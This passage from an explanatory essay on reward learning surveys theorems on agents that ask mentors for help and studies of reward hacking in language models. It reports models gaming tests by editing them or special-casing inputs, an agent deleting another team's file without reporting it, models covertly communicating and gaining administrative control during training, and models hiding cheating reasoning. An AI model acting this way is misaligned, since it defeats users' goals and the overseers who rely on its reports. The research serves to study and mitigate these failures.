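This theorem deals with traps but assumes that the agent sees its reward, while Kosoy's theorem about imperceptible rewards assumes that there are no traps. An agent that loses its reward signal in a dangerous place needs a guarantee that covers both problems. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests combining the two designs, using a known safe experiment to estimate reward, but leaves the proof for later. The combination might also make an agent easier to switch off. If the advisor responds to a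 delegation by starting to shut the agent down, and this fits a goal the agent considers possible, the agent would help with the shutdown.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't require a finite list of hypotheses. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

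Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A familiar action is worth 0.6 under all of them. A new one is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only the first two models, so the new action is worth at least 0.8 and it takes that action. With β = 0.96, it also considers the third model, so it takes the familiar action.

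An agent like this rarely explores, so it needs a mentor to show it what is possible. At each step, it picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it asks for help 15% of the time. It always asks for help when its worst-case value is 0.

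Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. It can even do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to favour the 1.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the chance that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

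(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its prior is c times w. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else, or asks the mentor if every option is worth 0.

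The designers never have to describe E, or even think of it, which would have helped Alice with the lava. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999.

The theorem also assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that E is simple enough for those models to detect. The agent must see its rewards, and they must stay above some positive minimum. The results about performance and asking for help hold only in the long run, and an exact version of the agent would take far too much computation.

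The proof applies to good and bad events alike. If nobody has ever pulled the fire alarm, pulling it is also unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't do it without the mentor. If letting the fire spread is unprecedented too, the agent may value every option at 0. It will then ask the mentor for help, which is sensible if the mentor is available.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

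In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent's overall chance is the product of its payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has already taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. Because it learns from the mentor's actions, it doesn't need to see its reward. The method assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones.

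Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for standard methods to learn, the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero as the run gets longer. The gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's also approaches zero, which is reassuring only if the mentor is safe.

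### Mentors who make mistakes

Everitt raised this problem in comments on a related design of Kosoy's, where the advisor was a soft maximiser, which favours better actions but gives every action some chance. Such an advisor will sometimes enter a trap, and so will an agent that relies on it. The 2019 theorem assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. If the advisor has a 0.1% chance of entering one at each delegation, ten delegations carry a risk of about 1%, and 1,000 carry about 63%. Asking less often therefore also reduces the risk from a fallible advisor.

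Everitt also asked why the agent wouldn't let the advisor make every decision. If a trap were infinitely bad and every action had some chance of leading to one, it would always be better to ask. Kosoy's agent stops asking because it treats an action as safe once the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. This reasoning fails if the advisor might also take unsafe actions.

In the leak example, suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. If pausing is worth 0, asking is worth 7 − 19e − D. If pausing is worth −20, asking is worth 5 − 35e − D. Errors matter more in this case because wrongly rejecting a good plan ruins the floor. With an error rate of 10%, the vacuum should ask only if D is below 2.5, compared with 6 when the owner is always right.

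It also matters what the agent asks the mentor to do. The vacuum's owner approves or rejects a plan, while the mentors in the three theorems choose the action themselves. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never come up with it. A person whose actions are safe to copy can therefore still approve a disastrous plan.

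### Questions that influence the answer

An agent that hands over control can't mislead the mentor through the wording of a question, but it still chooses when to hand over and what to do beforehand. It could frighten the mentor first, as the strawberry AI did with its tape. Kosoy's theorem rules out harm from this by assuming that the advisor avoids traps in every state, including states where the agent has just frightened the advisor.

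Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn that the mentor behaves differently after being frightened, because its models of the mentor can depend on everything that has happened. Their safety theorem excludes events that the mentor causes, so it doesn't rule out a disaster that the agent talked the mentor into. However, they also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably sees no use in any given unprecedented event, since it considers a model in which all reward ends once the event occurs. This removes the motive for a new kind of manipulation, but the agent may still have a motive to repeat a kind that has already happened and been followed by ordinary rewards.

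### Help that comes too late

In all three theorems, the mentor responds immediately (D = 0). An agent that might get no answer needs to decide how long to wait. Suppose pausing is worth −20, each minute of delay subtracts 1, and the owner either answers after three minutes or doesn't answer at all. If the answer comes, asking is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If it doesn't, the vacuum loses 2 for the message and 3 for the delay and then has to act anyway, for a total of −6. Asking is better than acting immediately only if the chance of an answer is above 62.5%.

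The vacuum could also ask before there is a leak. In a monitored decision process, the monitor's state can include where a human expert is, so the agent can plan its questions for when the owner is home. If the vacuum already knows whether the towel is safe, its expected reward when a leak happens is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it doesn't know and can't reach anyone, its best option is to act, with an expected reward of −1. Knowing in advance therefore adds 8 per leak, so asking a question that lowers its reward by 2 is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 25%.

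## Language models whose tests contradict their instructions

The vacuum cleaner could message its owner about the leak because its designers had given it that option. Most AI agents in use today are language models, and nobody designed them to treat reward as evidence. They face a similar problem whenever the test of their success contradicts what the user evidently wants.

A model's training algorithm alone doesn't settle how the model will interpret a test that contradicts its instructions. Standard training algorithms treat reward as the goal, since they make whatever earned a high score more likely. A model trained this way may still recognise a broken test and tell the user about it, and an algorithm that treats reward as evidence of the goal could still produce a model that tries to maximise test scores. Whether the algorithm treats reward as evidence and whether the trained model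 does are therefore separate questions, and most experiments address only one.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives trained language models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. One task is to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the correct count is 2, but the test passes only if the function returns 3. The prompt includes instructions to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is flawed. Any program that passes the tests violates the specification, so a model's pass rate measures how often it cheats.

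The tasks are 103 hard, self-contained puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two broken versions of each task's tests. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so the same input might have to give both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the known correct solution and an unchanged copy of the software against the broken tests, and threw out any task where either passed.

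The models could open and edit the test files, but the prompt prohibited editing them. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. Models cheated much less on the self-contained puzzles, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

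Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models often found ways to pass without editing them. In one case, GPT-5 created a kind of object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks both succeeded. Other programs counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer on the second call, or contained a special rule for the exact input in the test.

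An agent that treats tests as evidence might reasonably wonder whether 3 is the right count after all, because specifications go out of date and a test can record a decision that nobody wrote down. But a special rule for that one input is a poor response either way. It adds an error if the specification is right, and if the test is right, it probably leaves other inputs wrong, because whatever makes the answer 3 probably affects them too. Doubt about the specification is an even weaker excuse when the tests contradict each other, and GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of these conflicting tests.

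### What a change of wording does

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest asked the model to implement the specification and "pass all tests". No program could do both without cheating, so a model that cheated was still following part of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt left out the instruction to pass tests. The strictest prompt told the model to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain if it found one. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time.

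GPT-5 could evidently recognise a broken test, but under the looser prompts it did not habitually treat one as a reason to stop. The wording of the prompt made no significant difference to how well the models did on the original puzzles. Stricter wording helped less on the SWE-bench tasks, where replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

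In another version of the experiment, a model could end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. This worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The vacuum had the same choice at the leak, but here the model loses almost nothing by asking.

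Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them avoided that loss, though the models could still write special rules for particular inputs.

Other studies suggest that telling models not to cheat does not reliably stop them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts, two of which discouraged cheating, and checked all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. However, four of the models cheated more under one of the anti-cheating prompts than under the ordinary prompt. Cheating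 also shifted from web searches to probing the computers that ran the exercise, much as the AI in Arbital's example moved to a nearby alternative each time one of its drug plans was banned.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints a result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original prompt, the model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. All the rates in METR's table are multiples of 5, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per wording, and I wouldn't read much into the increase. But a model trying to work out the designer's intention should have cheated far less after that request, and the rate did not fall.

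### When a teammate has already cheated

Agents that work in teams get another kind of evidence about what their designers want, because they can see whether earlier work was accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with six models and 20,111 agents. Some agents had instructions stating that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the tests they can see. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, 33% of these agents cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

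When a cheat has been accepted, that is some evidence that the designers don't mind it. Rejection is evidence that they do, so an agent that wanted to serve their goal should avoid copying a rejected cheat. Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most still copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway.

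The label made some difference, but for many agents it mattered less than being shown that the trick existed. The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

### Newer models on ordinary tasks

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025 on tasks with no honest way to pass. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers newer models and ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent counts as cheating if it interferes with how its work is scored, meets the goal by a method that defeats the goal's purpose, or oversteps a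 limit it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
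| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are too rough to rank the best few models reliably. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

The gap between GPT-5's 76% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not show that the problem has almost gone. An agent in Gray Swan's scenarios can usually do what the user wants and still succeed, whereas in ImpossibleBench doing what the user wants means accepting failure. Definitions of cheating also differ. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that defeated the purpose of the task while staying in scope and breaking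 no explicit rule would be cheating by Gray Swan's definition but not by UK AISI's.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat less. Rogero compares several studies, some of which report more cheating from stronger models and one of which reports less.

Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests. In a September 2026 assessment of these incidents, the company acknowledged that it had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release checks. It has since added a hacking exercise that is misconfigured so that no solution exists within the permitted scope. It also reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

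### Does the model follow its grader or its developers?

You can't tell from a cheating rate why a model cheats. It might be pursuing the score, or it might have picked up a habit of making tests pass without representing a score, like the rubbish-collecting robot in Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

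Telling the model that the grader and the developers disagree works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy read the reverse. Both copies then worked on coding tasks where they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

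The documents have to describe both preferences. When they described only one in early trials, the models used it to infer what everyone else wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. A reward-as-evidence agent makes the same kind of inference from reward. But if the documents already say that the leadership wants honesty, the grader's preference is no further evidence of what the leadership wants. A model that cared about its developers' goal, and used reward only as evidence of it, would keep the promise.

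Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the earlier version and about 68 for the later one. The training algorithm treated reward as the goal, and the model came to behave as if it were. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

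To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The documents may still have favoured one side without anyone noticing. The results also cover a narrow set of mostly coding tasks, and the o3 versions are not the model that OpenAI released. Even so, the results are direct evidence against assuming that a language model will treat reward as evidence of what its developers meant.

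### Training on a faulty signal

An algorithm that treats the score as the goal reinforces anything that scores well, including cheats that developers haven't noticed. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in July 2026. It revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

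Developers can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of runs. Rogero notes that penalising reasoning that mentions cheating can teach models to hide the reasoning and cheat anyway. The penalty applies to what the model writes, so a model can avoid it by writing something else. Written reasoning is fairly good evidence of what a model is doing before it is penalised, but developers can no longer rely on it to check for cheating once the model is also trained to score well on it.

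### Asking for the cheat during training

If developers can't fix a faulty signal, they may be able to change what the model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the instructions to fit the faulty examples. Training a model on programs that pass a given test by hard-coding its answer normally teaches the model to hard-code. They added a line to each training prompt asking for code that works on the provided test and fails on other inputs, so that the examples showed a model doing as it was asked. When they removed the line after training, the model hard-coded much less than a model trained without it.

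This kind of training makes each example more probable, and −ln p can measure the pressure on the model to change, where p is the probability it already gives to the behaviour in the example. Suppose a model would hard-code 5% of the time unasked and 80% of the time when asked. Without the added line asking for hard-coding, the pressure is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. With the line, it is −ln 0.8, or about 0.2, which suggests why the example does little to make the model more inclined to cheat in general.

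The experiments covered four kinds of fault:

- **Hard-coded programs.** A small model, Qwen-2-7B, trained only on cheating solutions. With two of the four added instructions, it ended up writing better programs than it had before any of this training.
- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that a model lost by learning this pattern.
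- **Flattery.** A model learned mathematics from examples in which the user was always right. Most instructions asserting that the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
- **Abuse.** A model learned from replies on Reddit that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of five instructions made its own replies less abusive than a warning added only after training did.

If the calculation is right, instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly should also protect better. Wichers and colleagues found this in four out of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the calculation can't be the whole explanation, because none of the instructions added for Qwen produced any cheating before training, yet they still protected the model.

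The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In the flattery experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, so they don't show what happens when a model discovers its own cheats through reinforcement learning.

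The model also keeps what it has learned. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training prevented this under normal conditions. But the bad behaviour returned when the model was told that it was evil, and to some degree when the prompt only mentioned writing code, even secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same weakness in eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained in this way. The prompts that triggered bad behaviour in these copies did not trigger it in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

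Inoculation therefore changes the circumstances in which the trained model cheats, but not the training algorithm, which still teaches the model to reproduce every example. This is useful if those circumstances are rare, but they may not be for coding agents, because a user with a deadline might well write "just make the tests pass", which is close to an inoculating instruction.

### Giving less weight to doubtful rewards

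Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead changes the training algorithm so that the agent gives less weight to a reward when there are signs that it may be wrong. One sign is disagreement among several networks that each estimate an action's value, which usually means that the agent has little experience of that action. The other is disagreement among the people who rate the action. Unlike Dewey's value learner, the agent doesn't infer a goal from its rewards.

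The following example uses a simpler rule than Singha's. The agent divides the average of the ratings by 1 plus their standard deviation.

| Action | Three ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Shortcut that one rater notices | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Shortcut that nobody notices | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the agent considers only the average, it has no reason to prefer honest work to the shortcut that one rater notices. Discounting gives it a reason, but also increases the lead that the shortcut that fools everyone has over honest work, from 2 points to 5.5.

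Singha states the assumption that rules this out. The expected gap between the proxy reward R̂ and the true reward R* must satisfy

E[ |R̂ − R*| ] ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ)

where σₘ measures disagreement among the networks, σₕ measures disagreement among the raters, and f increases with both. For the method to give much protection, f must also be small when everyone agrees. That is reasonable for ambiguous tasks and random mistakes. It fails for the dust behind the bookcase, which every rater misses, and for a broken unit test, which returns the same wrong verdict every time.

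In a gridworld and simulated robot-control tasks, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero with up to 30% random noise in the ratings, but rose steadily with the other methods. The ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the experiments don't show how often real people would all miss the same fault. Singha also proves that the agent's value estimates settle on a single answer, but not that this answer matches the intended goal.

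None of the experiments used a language model. If developers trained one with discounted rewards, it would have less to gain from cheats that its raters disagree about. It could still learn to work out what the raters will agree on and aim for that, as the later version of o3 did with its grader.
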